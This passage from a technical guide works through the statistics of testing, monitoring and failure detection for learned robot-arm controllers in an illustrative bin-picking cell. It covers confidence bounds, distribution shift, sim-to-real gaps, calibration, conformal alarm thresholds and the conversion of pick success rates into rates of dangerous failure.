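People who reset the scene can unintentionally influence the result. For example, a tester who has seen the arm struggle with parts in the corner may start placing them nearer the middle. People also make mistakes when recording results. The TRI LBM Team had a second group check about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials, and the two groups disagreed about success in 2.31% of the checked trials. That level of disagreement hardly matters for a controller that succeeds half the time, but it is about as large as the 2% failure rate of an arm with a true success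 rate of 98%.

Finally, a statistically sound bound can describe a different system from the one the testers meant to evaluate. In an earlier round of the carrot experiments, an error kept the controllers' gripper-rotation commands from reaching the arm. Snyder and colleagues kept the results as a valid comparison of two controllers, but relabelled the controllers "PolicyA" and "PolicyB" because the results did not describe the original models.

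### A test plan for the picking cell

Suppose the integrator of the example cell wants to show that the arm succeeds in at least 98% of picks. If one failed pick in ten causes a jam, the arm needs that success rate to keep the operator's exposure low enough for a PL d stop.

The integrator first writes down what counts as a success, for example one part in the fixture within ten seconds of the start of the pick, undamaged, without human help and without contact with the bin wall. An empty grip counts as a failure even if the next attempt works. The integrator also fixes the controller version and lists the parts, bins and lighting that the claim will cover. If each kind of part has to reach 98% separately, each needs its own test.

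The integrator must next decide how many failures to allow. If the test allows none, 149 picks are enough to show a success rate of 98%, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. But an arm with a true rate of 99% would pass only 22% of the time, so the integrator would probably reject a good controller. With 1,000 independent picks and at most 12 failures, an arm at 98% passes about 4% of the time and an arm at 99% about 79% of the time. The arm from the brochure, with 980 successes in 1,000, would fail this test. Its record supports a claim of 97%. To show 98% with 1,000 picks, it would need an observed rate of almost 99%.

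The integrator then has to account for the correlation between picks from the same bin, which a pilot run with several bins can roughly estimate. If the correlation is 0.02, taking 20 picks from each bin gives a divisor of 1.38, so the test needs 1,380 picks from 69 bins and allows 16 failures. Picking all 250 parts in each bin would take about 6,000 picks from 24 bins. The first plan needs less than three hours of picking but many more bin changes. Since the last parts in a bin may be the hardest to reach, staff should fill the test bins to randomly chosen levels, from full to nearly empty.

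During the test, somebody who doesn't know which version is running tips parts into the bins without arranging them. A camera records every pick, and a second person reviews all the failures and a random sample of the successes. Nobody removes a pick from the count afterwards. Staff can stop at the seventeenth failure, because the arm can no longer pass. They can stop early for good results only if the plan specified a sequential test from the start.

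The plan also has to limit the number of attempts. Suppose five versions all have true success rates just below 98%, and each takes a test with a 5% risk of a false pass. The chance that at least one passes is up to 23%. The integrator can reduce the risk to 1% per test by allowing only 9 failures in 1,000 independent picks instead of 12, but then an arm with a true success rate of 99% passes only 46% of the time. It is usually cheaper to improve the controller before the formal test, using separate practice picks.

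If the arm fails 13 of the 1,380 picks, the integrator can report with 95% confidence that this version successfully places at least 98% of the listed parts under the test's bin and lighting conditions. The report should also give the 13 failures, the 69 bins, the assumed correlation and the number of versions tested earlier, so that a buyer can redo the calculation.

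## Why a tested success rate changes in the factory

The test plan for the illustrative cell supports a claim about one version of the controller working with the listed parts, bins and lighting. A factory rarely keeps all of these the same for long. Distribution shift is a difference between a controller's training or test conditions and its operating conditions. It can lower the success rate even if the controller stays the same.

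### What can change in the picking cell

Suppose a supplier starts delivering polished brackets instead of matt ones. The shape is the same, but the lamp above the bin leaves bright patches on the metal, and the controller may mistake the edge of a patch for the edge of a part. Sunlight through a roof window can cause the same problem for an hour each morning, and a test on three cloudy afternoons would not reveal it.

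A knock that tilts the overhead camera by one degree shifts the apparent position of a part a metre away by about 17 millimetres. If the open gripper has only 10 millimetres of clearance, it will miss. Worn gripper pads are harder to notice because the images look normal. The gripper closes in the right place, but the part slips out. A new bin with higher walls blocks paths that used to be clear.

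Conditions can also drift during a test. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites an evaluation on low-cost arms whose operators reported a misaligned camera and objects that wore down.

A confidence bound covers only the mix of conditions from which the test picks came. Running more picks narrows the estimate for that mix, but gives no information about polished brackets if the test bins contained none. The success rate in the factory is

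s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where each s is the success rate in one condition and w is that condition's share of the picks. If the arm places 98.5% of matt brackets and 70% of polished ones, and a tenth of the picks involve polished brackets, the overall rate is about 95.7%. Failed picks rise from 7.5 to about 22 an hour. If one failure in ten leaves a jam, the operator has to clear more than two jams an hour, which is enough to raise the required level of the protective stop to PL e. The 98% bound from the test is still correct for matt brackets.

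### Tests that change one condition at a time

In a simulator, researchers can move the camera without changing anything else, and two groups did this with LIBERO, the task set on which the fine-tuned GR00T scored 97.65%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks use the same instructions, objects and surroundings as its training tasks, with only slightly different starting positions. A controller can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

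Zhou and colleagues ran three vision-language-action models on altered versions of the tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The models succeed in more than 90% of the original tasks. In one group of tasks with the objects moved, OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt, and π0.5 succeeded in 38%. In another test, the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up. The arm reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper anyway.

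*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten controllers under seven kinds of change. The success rates of four controllers, in per cent, show how much the kind of change matters.

| Controller | Original | Camera moved | Different starting pose of the arm | Lighting changed | Objects moved or added | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
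| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 | 71.8 |

Someone choosing among these four by their original scores would see a spread of three points, but the spread is 55 points when the camera is moved. The first two rows also suggest that a second camera on the wrist is a useful precaution. It moves with the gripper, so a knock to the overhead camera lowers the success rate less.

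Rewording the instruction lowered the success rate less than many other changes did, because the controllers often ignored the instruction. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the controllers tended to go for the original object. This wouldn't matter in a cell that handles one kind of part, but if an operator switches between two brackets by changing the instruction, the arm might keep loading the old one into the fixture.

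These figures are from 2025, and newer controllers do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model's average success rate fell from 98.2% on the original tasks to 87.8% under the same seven kinds of change. That drop still means almost seven times as many failures, or 61 failed picks an hour instead of 9 for a robot making 500 picks an hour. The model did well with changed starting poses and backgrounds, but its developers acknowledge that their method doesn't by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements.

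A mechanic may never move the camera as far as these tests did, so an integrator can't use the percentages to forecast how the picking cell will perform. The studies are more useful as a list of conditions to vary in the cell's own test, starting with the positions of the camera, bin and fixture.

### The same controller in simulation and on a real arm

Hickok ran five controllers in a simulated copy of a small workspace and then on the real arm. None had trained on data from the real set-up. He reproduced 45 simulated layouts on a real table by projecting the objects' outlines into the camera's view, and used the same controller parameters in both tests.

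| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writing robot code, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The controllers rank in the same order in both columns, but every one did worse on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. A buyer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because GR00T's success rate fell more than twice as much as Galaxea's. The matching order is also a little lucky, since π0.5 succeeded only once more than MolmoAct2 on the real arm, 8 times against 7.

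GR00T put a single object into the bin in nine of nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. Much of that gap came from the bin's weight. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and slid easily, and an attempt counted as a failure if the bin moved more than half an inch. The arm was a hobby-grade model that costs about $120 to $150 in parts, so its success rates are a poor guide to an industrial robot's, but an integrator could also simulate a bin with the wrong weight.

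Robots sometimes succeed more often in reality than in simulation, so Hickok's recommendation to treat simulated success as an upper bound on real success isn't safe as a general rule. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points lower than real success. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that π0 stacked dishes in every real attempt and in 34% of simulated ones. A controller in *X2Real* (2026) placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and never in simulation.

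Simulators are better at ranking controllers than at predicting how often they succeed. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two controllers in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. Simulators can also rank controllers poorly. According to Hickok, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared simulation with 1,115 real runs of five controllers and found that the ranking from SIMPLER, a simulator that had ranked controllers well in earlier work, agreed only weakly with the real one.

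Developers often summarise the agreement between simulated and real success rates as a correlation, which can overstate the simulator's accuracy. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a perfect correlation of 1. Including controllers that always fail also raises the correlation. *Tacinf* (2026) reports 0.998 for eight versions of a controller and 0.961 without the two that never succeeded.

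The integrator of the picking cell needs to know whether the arm succeeds in at least 98% of picks, and a simulation with errors of 10 or 30 percentage points can't show that. A simulator that ranks controllers well can help the integrator choose which ones to test on a real robot. But the success rates of the controllers in these studies are often tens of points apart, so ranking them well doesn't show that a simulator could distinguish a 98% success rate from a 99% one.

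Real tests can also cover too few conditions. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks and ran two controllers on each, without knowing which was which. After each of the 612 comparisons, they also ran the other five controllers on the same task. The ranking from the paired comparisons alone was closer to the ranking from all 4,284 runs than was the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per controller. This evaluation somewhat favours the new method, because its data came from the same scenes as the reference ranking.

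Both tests used real arms, yet *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), the preprint behind AgentAI's deployment gate, cites the study as evidence that leaderboards based only on simulation underrate real performance. A later study, *RoboWorld* (2026), did compare simulated and real results. It replayed RoboArena tasks in a learned video simulator, starting from the real camera images, and its ranking of eight controllers closely matched the real one.

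### Reading a production record

A robot's production record can be better evidence than a benchmark, because months of commercial use expose the controller to sunlight, wear and new deliveries that a short test may leave out. But the company that sells the robot usually keeps the record, chooses the site and decides what counts as success.

A robot arm's success rate depends on whether it is counted per pick or per part. If an arm misses 2% of its picks and a second attempt works as often as the first, it places 98% + 2% × 98% = 99.96% of parts within two attempts. Its supplier could then claim that it "placed 99.96% of parts", although its success rate per pick is 98%. A claim of "490,000 parts placed" gives no success rate because it leaves out the number of attempts, which could be 500,000 or 700,000.

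Intervention rates also have to be given per pick or per hour. The picking cell has ten failed picks an hour, and if one in ten leaves a jam, somebody has to enter the cell once an hour. A supplier could advertise this as 99.8% of picks without human help. Even a test with no interventions in 100 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one every 33 hours. The buyer also has to ask whether the supplier counted remote help and whether somebody removed difficult parts before they reached the bin.

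Hours can mean time with the power on, time with the arm moving, or scheduled production time. Hickok's time limits for the language-model agent, for example, counted only the time in which it controlled the arm, not the time the arm stood still while the model computed. Including the waiting, the agent took a median of 197 seconds per attempt, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea alone. The illustrative cell has 7.2 seconds per pick, so a factory couldn't use an arm that needed long waits to achieve its success rate.

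### What an update leaves standing

Retraining replaces the controller that the integrator tested. The new version may have the same name and run on the same arm, but its parameters have changed, so it may respond differently to any image. Gao and colleagues therefore treat newly trained parameters as candidates that need validation before release. They also ask whether a controller can still do what it could before adaptation.

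Kim's results for GR00T show how far retraining can change a robot's behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the model collided in 8 of the 68 test scenarios and took 64.3 seconds on average. Afterwards, it had no collisions and took 2.2 seconds. It failed every scenario both times, so its success rate stayed at 0% despite these changes.

An update can also raise the average success rate while making the robot worse at handling some parts. Suppose it raises success with a common bracket by two percentage points and lowers it with a rare one by ten. If the common bracket makes up 90% of picks and the rare one 10%, the overall rate rises by 0.8 points. The developer would report an improvement, even though workers would have to clear more jams when the robot handles the rare bracket.

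Software or hardware changes can also alter the controller's behaviour, even when the parameters stay the same. A new camera driver may sharpen the images, and a slower computer may deliver each movement later. To check, the engineer can run recorded images through the old and new setups with the same random settings. If the outputs and their timing are identical, the earlier trial results still apply. If they differ, the engineer normally has to run new trials to find out whether the difference matters.

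| Evidence from before a retraining | Use afterwards |
|---|---|
| Success rate and its confidence bound | Describes the old version only |
| Definition of success, list of parts and plan for filling the bins | Still valid if the task is the same |
| Estimated correlation between picks from one bin | A starting point for planning, to check again |
| Recorded failures | Cases to repeat with the new version |
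| Performance level of the protective stop | Still valid if its hardware, software and settings are the same |
| Contact measurements for particular grips | Valid only if the new version exposes no sharper edge |

Rerunning recorded failures helps find errors that return, but passing these tests doesn't establish a success rate, because the failures aren't a random sample and the developer may have trained on them. Rerunning a failure in simulation can also mislead. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) gives an example in which engineers use a robot's logs and a scan to simulate a scene where it failed to open a drawer. The simulated robot approaches the drawer in the same way but opens it without difficulty.

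If the new version has to meet the 98% requirement, the integrator has to repeat the whole formal test. This takes less than three hours of picking plus the bin changes, so monthly updates are practical. With daily updates, the cell would spend much of its time on tests, or the integrator would have to rely on results from a controller the cell no longer uses.

### A warning after 100 picks

Monitoring can reveal a shift that nobody anticipated. Kim recommends tracking the success rate over a moving window of 100 cycles, with a warning when it falls by 5% and a critical alert at 10%. He doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative declines. For a controller that normally succeeds 95% of the time, the warning comes at 90 or fewer successes in 100 cycles under either interpretation.

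Suppose this controller stays at exactly 95% and its picks are independent. The chance of ten or more failures in a given window is

Σ C(100, i) 0.05ⁱ 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 10 to 100,

which is 2.8%. Nothing has gone wrong in any of these windows. At 500 picks an hour there are five separate windows of 100, so an engineer who checked only those would get a false warning about every seven hours.

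A moving window gives more chances for a false alarm because it changes with every pick. A warning starts when the window contains nine failures, the next pick fails and the pick that drops out was a success. This happens on about 0.16% of picks. The warning would come on about once every 75 minutes, or about 3,200 times a year, and last for 18 picks on average. The critical alert would come on about 28 times a year. Operators who find nothing wrong after most warnings will probably start to ignore them.

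This gets worse with real picks because neighbouring picks come from the same bin. With the test plan's correlation of 0.02, roughly 12% of windows within a bin would trigger the warning. This figure assumes that success rates vary between bins according to a beta distribution, a common model.

The same rule is also too loose for the arm with 98% success, because it gives a warning only when successes fall to 93. If one failure in ten leaves a jam, a success rate of 95% already produces two and a half jams an hour and requires a PL e stop. At 95%, only about 23% of windows would contain the at least seven failures needed for a warning, again assuming independent picks.

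Counting failures over a longer period distinguishes 98% success from 95% much better. The cell makes about 8,000 picks in a two-shift day, so it would average 160 failures at 98% and 400 at 95%. With a limit of 250 failures a day and the same correlation between picks, a false alarm would occur about once a year, and a full day at 95% would almost always exceed the limit. The correlation is an assumption, so the integrator should check these figures against the cell's first few weeks of operation.

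A knocked camera can make every pick fail from that moment on, and a daily count would reveal the problem too late. The integrator can add a rule that pauses picking after, say, eight consecutive misses on different parts. Both this rule and the daily count need an independent check of each pick, such as a switch in the fixture that detects the part. If the controller used the camera images to check the picks, polished brackets could cause both failed picks and errors in the count.

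## Confidence computed while the robot is working

Runtime confidence is meant to warn of a failure while the arm is still reaching for a part, whereas a count of failed picks reveals a problem only afterward. Many programs instead compute a failure score, which rises as failure becomes more likely. Either number needs a threshold, which determines how many failures the software misses and how often it stops the arm unnecessarily.

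### Where the number comes from

Some vision-language-action models compute probabilities anyway. OpenVLA splits each movement into seven parts, such as a shift along one axis or a turn of the wrist, and assigns a probability to every possible value of each part. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the seven values that the model chooses. The average can hide a low probability, since six values at 0.99 and one at 0.35 still average 0.90. Using the lowest probability instead would reveal it, but in their tests the lowest probability usually matched the real success rate less closely than the average did.

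These probabilities apply to the choice of the next movement, not the outcome of the task. After the gripper has dropped its part, the controller may still assign a high probability to moving to the fixture next. Controllers such as π0, which produce movements by refining random noise, don't output these probabilities.

Another approach is to compute the movement several times and check whether the answers agree. Engineers can train several models for this, which takes a lot of computation, or draw several samples from one model that includes randomness. Samples can disagree even when every movement would work. If two brackets are equally easy to reach, for example, half the samples may go left and half right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures entropy, which is low when the samples cluster around a few clear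 choices and high when they scatter. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the movement is right, because after a knock to the camera every sample may agree on the same wrong place.

Sampling also takes time. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) timed a method that draws 256 samples of each plan and compares them with the previous plan. It took 1.45 seconds per decision, while their own score took about 0.04 seconds. The illustrative cell has 7.2 seconds for a whole pick, which involves many decisions.

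Xu and colleagues' score measures distance from familiar data. They train a model on successful runs to convert camera features and joint readings into values that look like standard random noise. An unfamiliar scene produces values that are too large for such noise. Römer and colleagues use two neural networks. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to copy the first's output on scenes from successful runs. The second network copies that output poorly on unfamiliar scenes.

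Neither method needs examples of failures, but both detect unfamiliar scenes rather than failures themselves. The controller may handle a polished bracket well even though it looks new, and worn gripper pads can cause a failure without showing up in the images. Xu and colleagues also noticed that their scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

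A separate failure predictor learns from both successful and failed runs. In *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), a small network reads the internal values of a vision-language-action model just before the model produces a movement, and outputs a failure score. This adds less than a millisecond of computing time. When the researchers plotted these internal values, failed runs from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggested that one predictor could serve many tasks. Training the predictor requires collecting failed runs, however, and a failure with a new cause may not resemble them.

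Gu and colleagues compared these sources on simulated tasks the detectors hadn't been trained on. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores would give 50%.

| Source of the score | Failed run ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 54 to 62% |
| Disagreement between sampled movements | 62 to 71% |
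| Disagreement between successive plans | 65 to 74% |
| Distance from earlier runs | 58 to 74% |
| Separate failure predictor | 77 to 78% |

The ranges cover different versions of each method, and some methods worked with only two or three of the four combinations of model and simulator. On a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, one version of the predictor performed best. The other did about as well as a simple method that compares runs with stored ones, so training a predictor may help only modestly.

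### Calibration

A runtime confidence score is calibrated if actions scored 0.9 succeed 90% of the time, and likewise for every other value. To check this, an engineer groups past actions by score and counts the successes in each group. Suppose 20 hours of records from the illustrative cell look like this.

| Runtime confidence | Picks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,000 | 8,910 | 99% |
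| 0.90 | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 0.50 | 400 | 380 | 95% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of picks. Here it is

(9,000 × 0 + 600 × 0.05 + 400 × 0.45)/10,000 = 0.021.

That error is small, but the confidence is a poor basis for stopping the arm. If the arm skipped every pick rated 0.50, it would lose 380 good picks and avoid only 20 of the 200 failures. A program that gave every pick a confidence of 0.98 would have no calibration error, but nobody could use it to tell which picks would fail.

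Zollo and Zemel measured calibration for four vision-language-action models on LIBERO's simulated tasks. They tested 22 combinations of model version and task group, with 500 runs each, and used the confidence computed before the first movement. Calibration error ranged from 0.046 for MolmoAct, on tasks where it succeeded in 93.6% of runs, to 0.381 for OpenVLA on long tasks, where it succeeded in 53.2%. A high success rate didn't guarantee a small error. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of runs on one group of tasks but had an error of 0.162. Because it failed so rarely, its confidence must have been mostly too low.

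Their figures also allow a comparison between the models' confidence and a constant forecast that gives every run the same confidence, equal to the overall success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If the success rate is s, the constant forecast scores s(1 − s). For OpenVLA on tasks with 88% success, this comes to 0.106, while the model's own confidence scored 0.108. The constant forecast scored better than the models' uncorrected confidence in all 22 combinations. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast because the exact success rate is known only afterwards, and correcting the models' values would close part of the gap.

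Zollo and Zemel tried two ways to correct the model's confidence. The first was to give the model 20 rewordings of each instruction and average its confidence across them, while the robot still followed the original instruction. For OpenVLA on one group of tasks, this cut the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053. The second was to use the outcomes of earlier runs to fit a curve that converts the model's probabilities into better-calibrated ones. Fitting a separate curve for each of the seven parts of a movement worked better than using one curve for all of them, in some cases lowering the error by almost 20%.

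The calibration of OpenVLA's confidence estimates improved sharply until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot continue until it is close to an object, then halting it if its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In simulation, this rule would have stopped one run before the arm knocked over a wine bottle, but it would also have stopped another run that went on to succeed.

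All of these results come from simulation, and Zollo and Zemel warn against reading them as evidence that the models are safe in real use. An integrator can check calibration in the picking cell fairly quickly, because the arm makes 500 picks an hour. But failures are rare, and if only 20 picks are rated near 0.6, the success rate for those picks will be very uncertain even after hours of work.

### A threshold from successful runs

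Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn any failure score into a stop threshold with a limit on false alarms, even if the score is badly calibrated. For a 5% limit and 100 successful picks, the steps are:

1. Record the failure score throughout 100 successful picks that the detector hasn't trained on.
2. Keep the highest score from each pick.
3. Sort the 100 values from smallest to largest.
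4. Multiply 101 by 0.95, which gives 95.95, and round up to 96. The 96th smallest value is the threshold.
5. In later picks, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

This works because, if a new successful pick comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of 101 positions in the sorted list. Only the top five positions lie above the 96th value, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or just under 5%. With the 95th value as the threshold, the chance would be 6/101, which is too high.

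The limit applies on average over many sets of 100 picks. An integrator who collects one set might get unusually low scores and choose a threshold that is too low. For nine out of ten sets, the true false alarm rate would be between about 2% and 9%.

In the illustrative cell, 490 picks an hour succeed, so a 5% false alarm rate means about 25 needless stops an hour. Only ten picks an hour fail. Even if the detector caught nine of them, almost three quarters of its alarms would be false.

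A stricter limit on false alarms requires more data. A limit of α requires at least 1/α − 1 successful runs, which is 19 runs for 5% and 99 for 1%. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the integrator of the picking cell would need at least 489 successful picks. Collecting them would take about an hour, but the stricter limit would also raise the threshold, so the detector would miss more failures.

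Research robots work more slowly and may not produce enough data. In five of the eight set-ups with real arms, Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 successful runs for setting the width of the permitted range, too few for a guarantee at the 5% level they chose.

The guarantee also depends on how the integrator collects the picks. They should come from many bins, as in the test of the success rate. A distribution shift, such as a delivery of polished brackets, can raise the scores of successful picks and cause far more false alarms than the limit allows. Retraining the controller can also change the scores, so the integrator has to set the threshold again.

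Setting the threshold from the highest score in each successful pick limits false alarms over the whole pick. If each of 20 scores in a pick instead had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 64% of successful picks would trigger at least one. Scores also often rise and fall in a regular way during a task, which a fixed threshold ignores. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate the average score of successful runs at each moment, then use other successful runs to decide how far above this average a score may go. The limit on false alarms still applies to the whole run.

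This procedure does not limit how many failures are missed. A program that scored every pick at random would meet the same 5% limit but catch only about 5% of the failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the recognition of successes. A matching guarantee for failures would require examples of failures, which they avoid collecting because doing so could endanger the robot and its surroundings.

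That objection is weaker in the picking cell, where most failures are just an empty gripper. The cell produces 100 failed picks in about ten hours. If the integrator took the highest score from each of these picks and set the threshold just below the 5th smallest, the detector would miss no more than about 5% of later failures of the same kinds. This second threshold may be well below the first. If so, the integrator can't meet both limits with that detector and has to choose which error to tolerate. Neither guarantee would cover failures with new causes.

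### Results of the main failure detectors

Published detectors still miss many failures and raise many false alarms. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%.

| Detector | What it takes in | Runs it learns from | Tests | Main result |
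|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | Camera features and joint readings, with planned movements in some versions | Successes only | Four simulated and two real tasks | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms |
| SAFE (Gu and colleagues) | Internal values of a vision-language-action model | Successes and failures | Two simulators and 13 real tasks | Ranks a failed run above a successful one 77 to 78% of the time on new simulated tasks |
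| FIPER (Römer and colleagues) | Camera features, joint readings and sampled movements | Successes only | Three simulated and two real tasks | Balanced accuracy of 78% |

These results can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and measures differ. FAIL-Detect's figures are also higher than an integrator should expect, because they average the results of the best-performing score in each setting, and an integrator has to choose one score before knowing which will work best.

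FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the sampled movements are scattered. Römer and colleagues tested this rule with several thresholds and also tried raising an alarm on either sign alone. The last two columns of the table below apply the same rates to the illustrative cell.

| Alarm rule and threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Missed failures an hour | Needless alarms an hour |
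|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 65% | 0.9 | about 170 |
| Both signs, conformal range around an average curve | 72% | 84% | 2.8 | about 80 |
| Both signs, fixed conformal threshold | 59% | 87% | 4.1 | about 65 |
| Either sign, fixed conformal threshold | 93% | 43% | 0.7 | about 280 |

FIPER's headline result comes from the version in the top row, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. That version sets a separate limit for each moment, so the chance of a false alarm grows during the run.

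Even the two conformal thresholds that require both signs gave false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs, although the limits Römer and colleagues set averaged 5.5%. Their test runs included changed objects and starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and the thresholds for the two real tasks were based on only ten successful runs each. A picking cell with steady conditions and thousands of recorded picks should do better, but a buyer can't assume that a detector sold with "a 5% false alarm rate" will have that rate after the parts change.

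Xu and colleagues saw a stronger effect on real arms. They set thresholds in the original conditions, then gave the robot a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a green towel instead of the usual white or grey. Some detectors then flagged nearly every successful run. The researchers point out that many of those runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm, but a factory that counts finished parts would regard those alarms as needless stops. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked well when the researchers raised the camera by ten centimetres during a run.

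A correct alarm can also come too late. FAIL-Detect flagged one run when a part slipped from the gripper, which was too late to prevent the drop but still useful for starting a new attempt. Römer and colleagues found that scores summed over a whole run detect failures mainly because failed runs last longer. One version of SAFE sums its scores this way, so run length may explain part of its result, although the version that doesn't performed almost as well.

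### What the robot does after an alarm

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on what happens next. Gu and colleagues assume that the robot abandons the task or a person takes over. In the picking cell, the arm could open its gripper above the bin, back away and try another part. If this takes three seconds, 25 false alarms an hour would take up 75 seconds, about 2% of production time. If one failed pick in ten leaves a jam, and the detector catches nine failures in ten early enough to prevent a jam, jams would fall from one an hour to one every ten hours. This could be worth the lost time, because the operator would have to reach into the cell far less often.

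If every alarm sends the operator into the cell, however, the 25 false alarms and nine correct ones would mean more than 30 entries an hour, enough to raise the required level of the protective stop to PL e. A detector meant to make the robot more dependable would then expose the operator to the arm more often. Letting the operator check a camera image from outside would avoid most of these entries. Requests for help can also be reduced too far, since Gao and colleagues note that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety.

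*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help before it moves. A language model proposes several possible actions, and KnowNo keeps those that pass a threshold based on a chosen confidence level. The robot carries out the action if only one remains and asks a person if several do. For example, it might ask which part to pick up if an operator requests "the small bracket" and the bin contains two small types. KnowNo deals with uncertainty about what to do, so it wouldn't detect a bracket slipping from the gripper.

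*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), cited by Zollo and Zemel, combines both kinds of uncertainty. A checking program decides whether the robot should carry out an action, ask a question about the instruction or request help with the movement. This distinction would be useful in a factory because an operator can answer a question about a bracket from outside the cell.

Whatever the robot does next, the alarm is an ordinary control signal without a performance level, so it can't replace the protective stop.

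### What the tests count as a failure

Xu et al., Gu et al. and Römer et al. all present failure detection as a way to make robots safer, but they tested their detectors on task failure, not on harm to people. A run counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task, for example because a towel was badly folded or a block missed its box.

In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a person pulled the towel out of place after the robot had made the first fold. The run still counted as a success if the robot recovered and finished folding. The test therefore measured whether the detector could predict the state of the towel, not whether the arm moved safely around the person's hands.

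The same definition of success affects the threshold. Suppose the arm brushes the operator's sleeve in several picks but still places the parts. Those picks count as successes, so the integrator may include them in the 100 used to set the threshold. If touching the sleeve raises the failure score, including those picks raises the threshold, and the detector becomes less likely to react the next time the arm touches the operator's sleeve.

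A detector based on unfamiliar scenes might well react to a forearm in the bin if none appeared in its training runs. That would be a useful side effect, but nobody measured how often it happens or whether the alarm comes in time to stop the robot. FIPER would not raise an alarm if the controller's sampled movements still agreed, because it requires both an unfamiliar scene and disagreement among those movements. This requirement reduces false alarms on unfamiliar parts, but it could also suppress an alarm when the unfamiliar object is a person's arm.

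## From a success rate to a rate of dangerous failure

Developers count a learned controller's failures per attempt, while engineers count a safety function's dangerous failures per hour. A single division converts one rate into the other and shows how far apart they are.

Suppose the developer improves the arm in the illustrative cell from 98% success to 99.9%. At 500 picks an hour, it now fails once every two hours, or 2,000 times a year. Suppose also that the buyer removes the light curtain and relies on the controller alone to keep the arm away from the operator, with PL d as the aim. Dangerous failures would have to stay below one in a million hours. The arm makes 500 million picks in that time, so the permitted chance of a dangerous failure per pick is

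10⁻⁶/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁹.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same conversion for control programs that handle many inputs a second. The more inputs a system handles per hour, the smaller the share it can fail on and still meet the same hourly limit. The arm with a 99.9% success rate fails 500,000 times as often as this limit allows, but most of its failures only leave the gripper empty.

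### From failed picks to injuries

To get from failed picks to injuries, an engineer needs four more numbers. With N picks an hour and a success rate s, the injury rate per hour is

N × [(1 − s) × f + s × g] × e × c.

Here f is the share of failed picks in which the arm moves through the space where the operator reaches in, and g is the same share for successful picks. When the arm moves through that space, e is the chance that someone is there, and c is the chance that this person can't get out of the way. All the values below are assumptions.

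| Step | Assumption | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Failed picks | 0.1% of 500 | 0.5 |
| Failed picks with a hazardous movement | 1 in 100 | 0.005 |
| Successful picks with a hazardous movement | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 |
| All hazardous movements | | 0.01 |
| Hazardous movements with somebody there | Two minutes of reaching in per hour | 0.00033 |
| Injuries | Half of these people can't avoid the arm | 0.00017 |

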